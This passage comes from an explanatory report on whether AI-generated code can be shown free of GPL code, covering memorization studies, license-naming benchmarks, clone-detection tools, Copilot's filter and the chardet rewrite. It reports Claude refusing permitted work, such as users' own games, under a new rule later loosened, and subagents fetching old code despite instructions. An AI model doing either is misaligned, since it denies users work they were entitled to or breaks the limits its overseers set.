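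None of this covers the training data. Meeker suggests that AI can help with clean rooms by acting as a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the person responsible for the new code. A model can do this for a program it has never learned from. It probably can't for a public GPL parser, and a fresh session doesn't help, because every session uses the same weights. The firm can show its lawyer that the agent never opened the parser during the job, but to show that the model hadn't learned from it beforehand, the firm would need evidence from the model's developer, or a different model.

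## Does a model obey an instruction to exclude licensed code?

The firm can't inspect the model's weights, but it can put its condition in the prompt: "Do not use any GPL code." Like the rest of the context, this instruction changes which words the model is likely to write next. It can stop an agent from opening a file, because that is a separate step the model can skip, although subagents in the chardet rewrite fetched the old code despite such an instruction. When the model recalls code, it predicts one fragment after another, with no separate step in which it looks up the GPL parser and decides whether to use it. The instruction can only make some fragments less likely. For that to keep GPL code out, the model must have learned which of its possible continuations come from GPL code.

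### What models memorize

Repetition is the main reason a model memorizes a passage. If two hundred programmers have copied the GPL parser into their own repositories, and a developer trains on all of those repositories without removing duplicates, training adjusts the weights toward the same lines two hundred times. Distinctive wording also makes memorization more likely. Thousands of different lines can follow the start of an ordinary loop, so the model spreads its predictions among them. But if only one program grades damaged records as "bruised", "torn" and "lost", the same lines always follow those labels, and a model that has learned the program has little else to predict.

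*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that code models memorize frequent snippets more readily, but also memorize documentation, data structures and even unique pieces of code. They also memorize license texts, so a model may be able to reproduce the GPL without being able to identify the code it covers. Most reproductions were inexact, and the measured rates are lower bounds because no set of prompts extracts everything a model has memorized.

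To count exact copies, researchers choose a minimum length and search for matching strings. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) counted any string of at least 50 characters that also appears on the web. Earlier studies had required 50 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), which is about 150 to 200 characters. A low minimum also catches stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", while a high one misses more of the altered copies, because renaming a single variable breaks an exact match.

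Identifying near copies requires a similarity score or a reader's judgment. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether agents can rebuild AI tools for biology, measures how much of an agent's code matches the original in runs of at least 25 tokens. It also has a second model search the session transcripts for details that the agent could not have found in the supplied papers. *ReproBAIT* treats the two results together as a hint, not proof, because an agent can use memorized code without repeating it word for word.

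A match can also be a coincidence. To estimate how often, Aerni and colleagues asked models to write news articles about events from before and after their training data ended. Overlap with the web was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which the models could have read about. Memorization therefore explains a good part of the overlap, but far from all of it.

### How LiCoEval tells copies from coincidences

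*CodeIPPrompt* (2023), an early study of licensed code, tested older open and commercial models with prompts made from licensed programs, and all of them reproduced licensed code. The study attributed this to the large share of restrictively licensed code in the training data. Some developers had included such code on purpose, and some of it was included by accident because projects label their licenses inconsistently.

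*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) argues that open-source licenses permit reuse on conditions, so reproducing licensed code is not in itself a violation. It tests whether a model that copies code can also name the code's license. To identify copying, it uses the courts' concept of striking similarity.

They set their threshold with WizardCoder, a model whose training data is public. They took 10,000 Python functions from that data and another 10,000 from restrictively licensed projects that the data excluded, after removing any that resembled a function in the training set. They gave WizardCoder the code and comments that come before each function's body and had it write the body. Text similarity alone did not separate the two groups, because WizardCoder sometimes wrote a perfect match for a function it had never seen, usually a short one.

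The researchers therefore combined four conditions. The original function's body must have more than ten lines, and its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of different paths through the code, must be above 3. The model's version must score above 0.6 on at least one of three measures of text similarity and share at least one identical comment with the original. Twenty-four functions from the training data met all four conditions, and none of the unseen functions did.

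A second round with 20,000 new functions and one additional model produced 33 more cases, again all from the training data. Five experienced developers and three software lawyers reviewed these 33 pairs without knowing their origin. On average, each reviewer ruled out independent creation for 32.

The threshold gives few false alarms, but it misses a lot. WizardCoder had trained on all 10,000 functions in the first group, and the threshold flagged only 24. Output that reproduces a function line by line but drops the comments passes as original. Xu and colleagues accept this because they wanted cases that hardly anyone would dispute.

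### Fourteen models and their license answers

The benchmark contains 4,187 Python functions from widely copied files that state their license at the top. Half of the functions appear in at least 54 projects. Whenever a model's version of a function met the threshold, the researchers asked the model for the license. The last two columns show the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Strikingly similar outputs | Correct, permissive licenses | Correct, copyleft licenses |
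|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0% of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 40% of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0% of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 (0.98%) | 62% of 39 | 0% of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0% of 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29 (0.69%) | 81% of 26 | 0% of 3 |
| WizardCoder-Python-13B | 27 (0.64%) | 4% of 26 | 0% of 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25 (0.60%) | 82% of 22 | 0% of 3 |
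| Qwen2-7B | 20 (0.48%) | 95% of 20 | no cases |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 17 (0.41%) | 24% of 17 | no cases |
| StarCoder2-15B | 13 (0.31%) | 23% of 13 | no cases |
| CodeGemma-7B | 3 (0.07%) | 33% of 3 | no cases |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 (0.02%) | 0% of 1 | no cases |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 | no cases | no cases |

Xu and colleagues highlight rates of 0.88% to 2.01% for the three models that program best, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates don't apply directly to the firm's parser. The benchmark uses much-copied functions and gives the model their original opening lines, which makes copying more likely than in ordinary work, but its strict threshold undercounts copies.

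The models identify licenses less well than their scores suggest. Together, the 14 models produced only 25 outputs strikingly similar to copyleft code, and they named the right license for two of them, both from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored 85% on permissive code, but about 84% of the permissively licensed functions in the benchmark are under Apache 2.0. A model that always answered "Apache 2.0" could expect to score about as well, and it would get every copyleft case wrong, as GPT-4o did.

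A model predicts a license label, just as it predicted the assurance that came with the firm's parser, and for Python functions the most likely label is often Apache 2.0. Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies also filter their models' answers to avoid acknowledging copyleft sources. The firm's instruction could have a similar effect without any filter. The words "no GPL code" are much more clearly connected to a GPL notice than to the code beneath it, so the model may well drop the notice and keep the code.

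### Why a model can copy code without knowing its source

Training does little to teach a model where code came from. Many projects state their license in a separate file, which may never appear with the code during training. When the license notice is at the top of the file, the model learns to predict the code that follows it, which doesn't train it to identify the license from the code. A function copied into fifty projects may have appeared under several licenses, or under none.

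*Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) examined the web links that Gemini and Bing Copilot attach to their code. Both assistants offer the links as further reading about the topic, not as the source of the code, so the links don't establish where the code came from. The assistants still produced some code that matched existing code word for word.

Researchers have tried to train models to make the missing connection between an answer and its source. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each of 100,000 invented documents an identifier. Each document listed facts about several fictitious people, such as that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams. They trained a small model on the documents with the identifiers inserted, then used questions about half of the documents to teach it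 to answer and name the document. On questions about the other half, when the model answered correctly, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time.

That result depended on repeating the identifier after every sentence, which added about 80% to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. When the identifier appeared only at the end of each document, the model linked it to the whole document and couldn't name the source of an individual fact. It did better if it first recited the rest of the document, but this is slow and, for licensed code, would mean reproducing more of that code.

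Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved on to real documents from Wikipedia, the wider web and scientific papers, along with some newly written ones. When they only added titles to the documents, a model with 7 billion weights cited correctly 2.4% of the time on two of their four tasks. They then generated seven times as much extra training text, which reworded the same facts and had the model name the source. This raised correct citations to between 24% and 33%, depending on the task. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 23% on Wikipedia, where the title is often just the subject of the question, and zero on the two other tasks they gave it.

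Even a much better score would not assure the firm of where its code came from, because these experiments count a citation as correct if the document supports the answer, whether or not the model learned from it. In the invented biographies, each fact appears in only one document, so the supporting document is also the one the model learned from. But the same code can appear in fifty projects, and a model could cite an MIT-licensed copy of the checksum routine when it had learned the routine from the GPL parser.

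### Copying by the models of 2026

The models in LiCoEval are more than two years old and could complete single functions, while current models write whole programs. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 current models on 186 tasks, each based on a real GitHub project. An agent started with an empty workspace, no network connection and a specification that described how the program should behave but left its internal design open. In 67.7% of its attempts, the best model, Claude Opus 5, produced a program that passed every hidden test.

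For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, overlap with the original project exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks each, or about one task in seven. Eight of the other models never exceeded 50% on any task. Memorization is the most likely explanation. The agents had no way to fetch the originals, and the specifications alone probably don't explain the overlap, because all the models worked from the same ones.

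A promise of context exclusion would be true for every one of these tasks, but a customer could still find that more than half of the finished program matched the original. The agents received only the specification, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done if asked not to copy.

### Prompts against copying

Aerni and colleagues tested such a request on models from 2024. They gave the models 3,696 everyday prompts for letters, stories, essays, reviews and tutorials, and compared the answers with ten terabytes of web text. On average, 7% to 15% of a model's output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appear online. Human writing on comparable topics overlapped far less, except for some movie reviews that plagiarized older ones.

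None of the prompts was explicitly a coding task, yet when the researchers examined the longest copied passage from each of nine models, six of the passages contained code. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server.

They then repeated part of the experiment with two different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. One was the general prompt Anthropic used for Claude, and the other specifically discouraged reproducing existing text. With the second prompt, average overlap fell from around 16% to around 6% for Meta's Llama models, and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models.

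The general prompt barely affected copies longer than about 100 characters. The specific prompt also reduced long copies and shortened the longest, but some answers still contained copied strings of 600 to 700 characters, at least three times the length of the 200-character `read_record` function from the GPL parser.

So an instruction not to copy reduces copying in both the average and the worst case, but doesn't eliminate it in the worst case. The firm cares mostly about the worst case, because one substantial passage from the GPL parser would make its promise false.

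Part of the improvement in the average may also come from rewording. If a model changes two words in a familiar phrase, the exact match disappears, although the sentence still comes from the same source. This could strengthen a claim of non-resemblance but not one of counterfactual independence, since a model that rewords what it learned from the GPL parser still depends on the parser.

### What ten thousand clean samples prove

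The firm could test its instruction by having the model write many programs under it and searching each one for copied GPL code. Suppose it finds none. Let p be the probability that a single output contains a copy. If the outputs are independent, the probability that n of them are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The firm wants the largest p that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time. It sets the expression equal to 0.05 and takes logarithms. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

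p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If n samples contain no copies, the copying rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 10,000 clean samples, that is 0.0003, or 300 copies in a million outputs. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't prove it. To lower the limit to one copy in a million, the firm would need three million clean samples.

The same rule applies to LiCoEval, where GLM-4-9B produced no strikingly similar output in 4,187 attempts. That result is compatible with a rate of about 700 in a million on functions of that kind. None of the first 10,000 unseen functions met the similarity threshold, so its false alarm rate could be as high as 0.03%, compared with the 0.24% of training functions that it flagged.

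The calculation assumes the search finds every copy. If it finds only half of them, the limit doubles to 600 in a million. The calculation also assumes the samples are independent and resemble the work the firm will request. If the firm runs one prompt 10,000 times at the setting where the model always chooses the most likely next token, it gets essentially the same answer each time, so it has only one independent sample. If it tests on a broad mixture of tasks, the result limits only the average rate of copying over that mixture. Parsers for this old format might be a tiny part of the mixture and have a far higher rate, especially if the GPL parser is the only well-known example.

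### Anthropic's rule against recreating games

Users had been rebuilding existing games with Claude, and one said they had remade *Terraria* overnight. Around 27 October 2026, Anthropic tried to keep Claude away from other people's work by instruction alone, adding two sentences to the prompt that Claude Code sends to the model Opus 5.5. *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026) reports that the first tells Claude to build original games, genre games and games based on the user's own material. The second forbids recreating a specific existing game, "even if it is renamed or called original".

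Developers noticed the refusals before they knew about the rule. On 30 October, after a user had published the rule's wording, Anthropic's Addy Osmani confirmed it in a post and said that using Claude to infringe intellectual property violates the company's usage policy. He also asked people to send him cases in which Claude had refused requests involving their own work. *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026) quotes the post.

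3DM's *Anthropic调整Claude Code指令 限制复刻特定既有游戏* (2026), a report from a Chinese gaming site, mentions complaints that Claude might refuse to make a digital version of a user's own board game. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* adds that users reported refusals of reverse-engineering work, which the two-sentence rule doesn't mention. By 5 November, Anthropic had loosened the rule. Claude now responds to requests for a copy of an existing game by offering to build an original one in the same genre, and Osmani acknowledged that Claude had resisted projects it should have built (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*).

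This rule is much easier to follow than the firm's. Claude can recognize a request to rebuild *Terraria* because the game's name is in the prompt, though it still made mistakes when the name or the ownership was unclear. When a user asks for a parser, the prompt contains only the name of a file format. Claude can't tell from that whether its answer will draw on GPL code, which depends on the weights.

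Mistakes under one rule are also easier to notice than mistakes under the other. If Claude refuses to build a developer's own game, the developer knows immediately and can complain. Such complaints led Anthropic to revise its wording within about a week. But a parser that contains GPL code against instructions reads files just as well as one that doesn't, so the firm won't notice the mistake unless it compares the code with existing programs.

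## What can code-similarity tools prove?

A firm can use software to compare a model's code with existing programs. Universities use similarity tools to find copied homework, and companies use them to find open-source code in their products. The tools work the same way on code written by a model. They test only whether the code resembles other programs, and the results depend on which changes a tool ignores and which programs it searches.

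### Four types of clone

Suppose the GPL parser contains this function, which adds up the bytes of a record and keeps the remainder after dividing by 256:

```python
def checksum(data):
    total = 0
    for byte in data:
        total = total + byte
    return total % 256
```

A model could return any of these versions:

```python
# Type 1: new layout and comments
def checksum(data):
    total = 0    # running total

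    for byte in data:
        total = total + byte
    return total % 256

# Type 2: new names as well
def control_sum(block):
    acc = 0
    for x in block:
        acc = acc + x
    return acc % 256

# Type 3: statements added and changed
def control_sum(block):
    if not block:
        return 0
    acc = 0
    for x in block:
        acc = (acc + x) % 256
    return acc

# Type 4: different code, same result
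def control_sum(block):
    return sum(block) % 256
```

Researchers call matching pieces of code "clones" and sort them into four types. The borders between types are vague. In *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) point out that the usual definitions don't limit how many statements can change before a Type-3 clone becomes a Type-4 clone.

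A Type-4 clone is also weak evidence of copying. The model could have shortened the GPL function, or it could have written `sum(block) % 256` without having learned from that function, because this is the obvious way to do it in Python. A 1993 definition that Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul quote even allows for an author who doesn't know the other function exists.

### How JPlag matches tokens

JPlag, the tool in the chardet dispute, ignores the changes that are easiest to make. *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*, by Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen, describes how it first turns each program into a string of tokens that represent its structure. It drops layout, comments and names. The original `checksum` and its Type-1 and Type-2 versions all become roughly "begin function, assign, begin loop, assign, end loop, return, end function".

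JPlag then looks for the longest run of tokens that appears in both programs, marks it so that it can't count twice, and looks for the next longest. It stops when no run of the minimum length remains. The runs can be anywhere in the two programs, so moving functions around doesn't hide them. If c is the number of tokens in all the shared runs, and the two programs have a and b tokens, their similarity is

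2c / (a + b).

The minimum match length excludes chance matches, but it also excludes short copies. JPlag's default for Python is 12 tokens, and `checksum` has about seven, so JPlag would miss an exact copy of `checksum` unless the code around it matched too.

### Winnowing with numbers

Comparing whole programs this way takes too long when there are millions of them. In *Winnowing*, Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken proposed storing a small set of fingerprints for each program and comparing only those. Copydetect and MOSS, a widely used plagiarism-detection service, both use this method.

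Take the loop from `checksum` and write N for every name. It has ten tokens: `for N in N : N = N + N`. The tool slides along them five at a time and computes a hash for each group, a number that is always the same for the same five tokens. These hashes are made up:

| Five tokens | Hash |
|---|---|
| `for N in N :` | 62 |
| `N in N : N` | 15 |
| `in N : N =` | 48 |
| `N : N = N` | 33 |
| `: N = N +` | 91 |
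| `N = N + N` | 27 |

The tool then takes every run of four consecutive hashes, called a window, and keeps the smallest hash in each. The windows here are (62, 15, 48, 33), (15, 48, 33, 91) and (48, 33, 91, 27), so it keeps 15 and 27 as fingerprints.

Now suppose another program contains the first eight of these tokens and then continues differently. Eight tokens yield four hashes, which fill a whole window. That window is (62, 15, 48, 33) in both programs, so the tool keeps 15 in both and finds the match. This works for any shared run of eight tokens, wherever it occurs. With groups of k tokens and windows of w hashes, the tool is certain to catch every shared run of at least

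w + k − 1

tokens, here 4 + 5 − 1 = 8.

If the programs share only seven tokens, they have three hashes in common (62, 15 and 48). If the hashes on either side of these in the second program are 4 and 9, every window that includes 15 also includes a smaller number, so the tool never keeps 15 and misses the match. It would have caught the match if the neighboring hashes were larger. The tool may therefore catch or miss a run of five to seven tokens, depending on the neighboring hashes. It never catches a run of four or fewer, because no group of five fits inside it.

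On random data, this method keeps 2/(w + 1) of the hashes, or 40% with windows of four hashes. A larger window saves space but lengthens the shortest matching run that the tool is sure to catch. Groups of five tokens are too short for most code, since nearly any program that adds things up in a loop contains the eight tokens above. Schleimer and colleagues advise choosing the smallest group size, k, that rules out coincidences.

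### Trees and embeddings

Other methods compare the structure of code rather than the order of its tokens. A parser can turn code into a syntax tree, which records how its parts are nested, such as an assignment inside a loop inside a function. A tool can then count how many parts it would have to insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into another. Moumoula and colleagues suggest that this could help where tokens differ, though they didn't test it. It would help with the Type-3 version of `checksum`, which still has an assignment inside a loop, but the Type-4 version has no loop to compare.

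Embeddings handle renaming differently. A neural network is trained to turn similar pieces of code into similar lists of numbers. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) trained such a network to match short fragments to the files they came from. They replaced some recurring words with random strings in half of the training fragments. Their system picks the 100 files closest to a fragment and then ranks only those with winnowing, which avoids comparing fingerprints across the whole collection. On renamed fragments from 100,000 files, it did about as well as winnowing alone when the fragments were 30 tokens long, and up to 5.4% better when they were 60 tokens or longer.

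Gurioli and colleagues left out Type-3 and Type-4 clones. They argue that heavily changed code may be a reworking of one file or a generalization from many, so there is no single correct source for a tool to find. The firm would have this problem with any method, however accurate.

### Searching public code

The firm learns only about the programs it thought to compare, even if the comparison is perfect. It knows of one GPL parser for its format, but there may be others. Snippet scanners search a large index of open-source code instead. SCANOSS computes winnowing fingerprints on the customer's own machine and sends only those to its index, which holds more than 100 million files according to OpenChain's *SCANOSS*. SCANOSS first checks whether a file matches an entire package, then whether it matches an entire known file, and finally whether it shares a snippet with one.

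ScanCode, an open-source scanner, mainly reads license texts and copyright notices. In *Detecting Method Level License Conflicts in the Worldwide Software Ecosystem*, Islam, Kaipa and Jansen note that it works poorly on code that carries no such notice. It is therefore likely to miss a GPL function that a model reproduces without its notice. They instead used SearchSECO, which stores a hash of each function with its source project's license and can match functions whose names have changed. It found more than 30,000 apparent license violations in about 3,500 repositories from leading software companies, though they acknowledge that such loose matching can produce false positives. SearchSECO will also report the wrong license if someone has reposted GPL code under that license.

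These indexes can also miss model output, because a model may write a slightly different version each time, and a small change in a fragment gives it an unrelated hash. AboutCode's *MatchCode* describes a tool that gives similar fragments similar fingerprints and counts the bits in which they differ. AboutCode's *Testing for live approximate search of GenAI code* describes how the tool's developers test it. They index the 50,000 most depended-on packages from npm, the main JavaScript collection, and search that index for matches with 100 programs written by GPT-4.1. A person then reviews whether each match, or the lack of one, is correct.

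Oscar Goñi, a systems engineer at the Argentine university UNICEN, used SCANOSS to run a search like LiCoEval's with a much larger index. Sessionize's *LLM-generated code and open source license compliance* puts the index at 35 times the size of the original reference data. According to OpenChain's *How big is the risk of using LLM-generated code* (2025), his findings suggest that similarity in model output may be more common than earlier work indicated. A larger index should produce more matches anyway, because it contains more originals and more code that looks alike by chance. Goñi presents such lightweight matching as a starting point for closer analysis, which seems the right use for it.

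### Copilot's filter

Some coding assistants run such a search themselves. In June 2022, GitHub gave Copilot users a filter that blocked suggestions matching at least 150 characters of public code, not counting whitespace, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). The GPL parser's `read_record` function is exactly 150 characters long without whitespace, so a complete copy would have just met the threshold. Its last line, which contains the only design that copyright might protect, has 28 characters, too few to trigger the filter on its own.

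GitHub later added a second option, code referencing, which shows the user the matching suggestion, the repositories that contain the code, and the licenses found there. GitHub states that Copilot now compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters together, with an index of every public repository on GitHub.com. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, and it doesn't include private repositories or code hosted elsewhere. Copilot also doesn't check code that users typed or suggestions they altered. Usually, fewer than 1% of suggestions match.

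Copilot's coding agent has had code referencing since February 2026. It marks matching code in its session log and links to the original, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). It has no filter, so even if a company has set its policy to block matches, the agent writes the code and records the match. A firm that has the agent write its parser therefore needs someone to read the log and remove the matching code.

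### How accurate are the tools?

Tests of clone detectors usually report recall, the share of real clones that a tool finds, and precision, the share of its reported clones that are real. Both depend heavily on the code. When Prechelt and colleagues tested JPlag on student programs of about 263 lines each, it found every copy and raised no false alarms. On a 43-line exercise that left little room for variety, it found 67% of the copied pairs, and only 36% of the pairs it reported were copies. Across all the test sets, JPlag reliably detected more than 90% of the 77 copies, which included the students' own and others that the researchers had invited people to disguise. Most of those people spent between 7 and 40 minutes on the disguise, and a coding agent can make far more changes in 40 minutes than a person can.

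Newer detectors are neural networks, and they look excellent on BigCloneBench, a collection of millions of pairs of Java functions. *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging* (2026) sorts the results by how much the two functions have in common:

| Type of clone | Recall |
|---|---|
| Types 1 and 2 | 1.000 |
| Type 3, strong or moderate similarity | 1.000 |
| Type 3 with weak similarity, and Type 4 | 0.895 to 0.900 |

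The firm can't rely on the favorable result in the last row, because Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found that most of the benchmark's labels are wrong. The benchmark's judges looked at one function at a time and marked whether it performed a certain task, such as copying a file, even if it mainly did something else. The builders then automatically paired functions marked as performing the same task and counted each pair as a clone. From a sample of 406 such pairs in the hardest category, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul estimate that 93.9% don't do the same thing overall.

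A detector can therefore score 0.9 in that row by learning how the benchmark assigns its labels. One earlier study got high scores from a simple model that compared only the names in the code. The flaw may affect results in 128 of the 179 papers that Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul reviewed. They did not examine the labels for Types 1 to 3, so the perfect scores for those types may well be sound.

General language models can also compare code. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) found that their precision stayed fairly high, but most found fewer clones as the two pieces of code became less alike, and none performed comparably on datasets from different sources. The prompt's wording also affected the results. One prompt stressed that clones must do the same thing, which may have led the models to reject some renamed copies because the function names differed.

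### Chardet's scores

The history of chardet is a good test of the tools, because for most of its releases everyone agrees that the new version came from the old one. Blanchard ran JPlag and Copydetect on each consecutive pair and on the first and last versions. These are five of his comparisons:

| Versions | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average | Copydetect maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
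| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% | 93.75% | 100% |
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% | 71.78% | 99.94% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% | 100% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% | 59.21% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |

Version 6.0.0 shows how an average similarity score can hide copying. Blanchard carried the detection code over from 5.2.0 unchanged and considers 6.0.0 a derivative work, still under the LGPL. Yet JPlag's average similarity for the two versions is only 3.30%, close to the 3.0% median that Moumoula and colleagues measured between unrelated programs.

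JPlag's average and maximum scores differ so much because the average divides the shared tokens by the size of both programs together, while the maximum divides them by the size of the smaller program. Blanchard added so much training infrastructure to 6.0.0 that, judging by the two scores, it has nearly fifty times as many tokens as 5.2.0. The shared code made up 80% of the old version but a very small share of the new one. Copydetect compares the versions file by file and gave several of the detection files a score of 100%.

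The same effect makes the 0.04% average for version 7.0.0 nearly worthless as evidence. JPlag found 47 shared tokens, which are 1.30% of the new version, so 7.0.0 has about 3,600 tokens. An average of 0.04% means the two versions together have about 235,000. Even if Claude had copied every token of 7.0.0 from the old version, the average would have been only about 3% (2 × 3,600 / 235,000). The maximum of 1.30% is the score that supports Blanchard, because a complete copy would have raised it to 100%.

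He also published the three matches behind it, which are stronger evidence for his case than any percentage. In one, both versions have a block of import statements, but they import different things. In another, both set up a command-line program in the standard way. The third matches a list of language codes with a series of settings that all start as false. These look alike only after JPlag has removed the names.

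Copydetect's maximum of 59.21% is just as harmless. It comes from a three-line file that starts the program, and nearly every Python package has one like it. A match of about 10% between the new detector and `universaldetector.py`, an old file that Claude's subagents read during the rewrite, deserves more attention. The match includes the interface, which Blanchard kept on purpose, and a table of equivalent encodings. According to his transcripts, the subagents took a table of renamed encodings from the old code, and this is probably the same one. Blanchard argues that anyone would arrive at such a table from the published standards. Copyright may not protect a short table of facts, but the table looks copied, and only the transcripts suggest how it got there.

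### Matches that are not copies

Chance matches become more common as an index grows, because somebody has already written most short pieces of code. To show users that code referencing works, GitHub suggests asking Copilot for FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program counts and replaces certain numbers with words. One sample log lists two matches, one to a file under the GPL and one to a file with no known license. A match to a GPL file does not prove that a firm whose code contains FizzBuzz has used GPL code.

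Raising the minimum match length reduces false matches but also misses more real copies. Some false matches can remain because a file format can require everyone who implements it to write the same long passages.

Moumoula and colleagues measured how much of the similarity between two programs comes from their doing the same task. They looked for traces of the original in their agents' rewrites, such as the external libraries a program loads and its distinctive strings and numbers. The rewrites contained 54% of the original's libraries, and so did separate programs that one of the researchers wrote for the same tasks without copying from the originals. Unrelated projects contained 10%. Shared libraries can therefore come from the task rather than from copying, since any face-swapping program, for example, needs much the same ones. The comparison is imperfect because the researcher had read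 the originals, but it shows why the firm should compare its parser with other parsers and not just with unrelated programs.

### Copies that leave no match

If a model copies the GPL parser's three grades of damage and its chains of repair functions but writes new code for each function, the token strings may have little in common. A court applying the Altai test could still consider that structure. The chardet scores could also miss copied structure, so Blanchard compares the two architectures as well. The old library runs many detectors side by side, while the new one processes text in twelve successive stages. This comparison is more relevant to copied structure than JPlag's percentage, but it relies on Blanchard's own description and judgment.

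Translating code into another programming language can hide even a close copy. In early 2026, an AI agent translated ScanCode from Python into Rust. Ombredanne writes in *An AI agent ported our codebase from Python to Rust* that the agent first tried an existing Rust library, then followed ScanCode's code more closely when the results were poor. The port kept the core algorithms and organization but dropped the copyright and license notices, and its makers called it an independent rewrite. Ombredanne is ScanCode's lead maintainer, so this is one side's account. If he is right, both standard checks would fail, because JPlag uses separate tokens for each language and can't match Python against Rust, and a scanner that looks for notices would find none. He recommends MatchCode, which looks for similar algorithms and structure across languages, but says it is not a complete solution.

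A code-similarity tool can only match code that is in its index. If a programmer publishes a GPL-licensed parser only on her own website, Copilot's search won't find it, even when the model reproduces it word for word. The model may well have learned from that site, because its developer could have collected training data from anywhere on the web. The search index and the training data are different collections, and usually nobody outside the developer knows how much they overlap.

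### What a low score is worth

The rewrites by Moumoula and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a low JPlag score should change the lawyer's mind. Their agents always had the original in the workspace. Even so, 22 of the 54 ground-up rewrites scored no more than 10.5% against it, which was the highest score between any two unrelated rewrites. Now suppose that truly independent parsers always score that low, the assumption most favorable to the firm. A low score then multiplies the odds that the agent had the original by

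(22/54) / 1 ≈ 0.41.

If the lawyer initially thought there was a 50% chance that the agent had the original, the low score reduces that to about 29%. This is some evidence that the agent didn't have it, but much weaker evidence than a score of 2% or 3% seems to provide.

It also assumes that the firm ran the agent once. Scores varied widely between identical runs. Three attempts by Claude at the same project scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. In all 18 combinations of agent and project, at least one of three runs scored below 25%. So, at least on projects like these, a firm that can run its agent three times and publish only the lowest score will get below 25% whether or not the agent had the original, and that score doesn't change the lawyer's odds. Moumoula and colleagues advise asking how many runs there were and how the firm chose among them.

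A high score is much stronger evidence. Twelve of the 54 rewrites scored 25% or more, and none of the 1,215 comparisons between unrelated rewrites did. The lawyer would still have to rule out the file format as the cause of the similarity. The study can't settle that question, because it included independent programs only if they scored 0%. Even a long, distinctive match shows only that the parser resembles a particular program, which may not be the one the model learned from.

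## Can an output be traced back to the training data that shaped it?

A match in a public index doesn't show whether the model trained on the matching file. A developer can settle that by making its training data searchable, but the lawyer still won't know whether the file influenced the parser. Even if the model trained on a GPL file with the same checksum routine, it might have learned to write the routine from other sources. Finding out requires estimating what the model would have done without that file. Researchers call this training-data attribution, and it usually takes calculations on the model itself as well as access to the data.

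### Searching the full training data

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo language models, so outsiders can search all of it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the data within seconds. For the 32-billion-weight OLMo model, it covers 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from every stage of training.

The tool relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Suppose the model writes "graded as missing", and the only similar phrases in the training data are "graded as lost" and "graded as torn". The tool looks up the model's phrase and finds that it would fall between those two entries. One of the two neighbors always contains the longest match for the phrase, here "graded as". The tool runs this search from every token of the answer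 in parallel, then drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

Most of the remaining matches are ordinary phrases. To find the distinctive ones, the tool multiplies the training-data frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match. An average answer of 458 tokens takes 4.46 seconds to trace on a machine without graphics processors, although the index needs 40 terabytes of fast storage.

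The tool suits prose better than code. A match can't continue past a line break or a period, so even a perfect copy of the GPL parser's `read_record` function would appear as short matches, none longer than a line. The filter might then discard most of them as too common. Gurioli and colleagues also consider exact matching too sensitive to small changes for this purpose.

*StarCoder* (2023) released a coding model with a keyword index of its training files and a tool that checks whether a piece of code was in them. Gurioli and colleagues built their tracker on a sample from the dataset used to train its successor, StarCoder 2. They tested the tracker on fragments cut from the sampled files, so they knew which file each fragment came from. But no model wrote the fragments, so the test doesn't show that the tracker can find the files that shaped a model's output. They also state that finding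 a similar file doesn't establish that the model memorized it.

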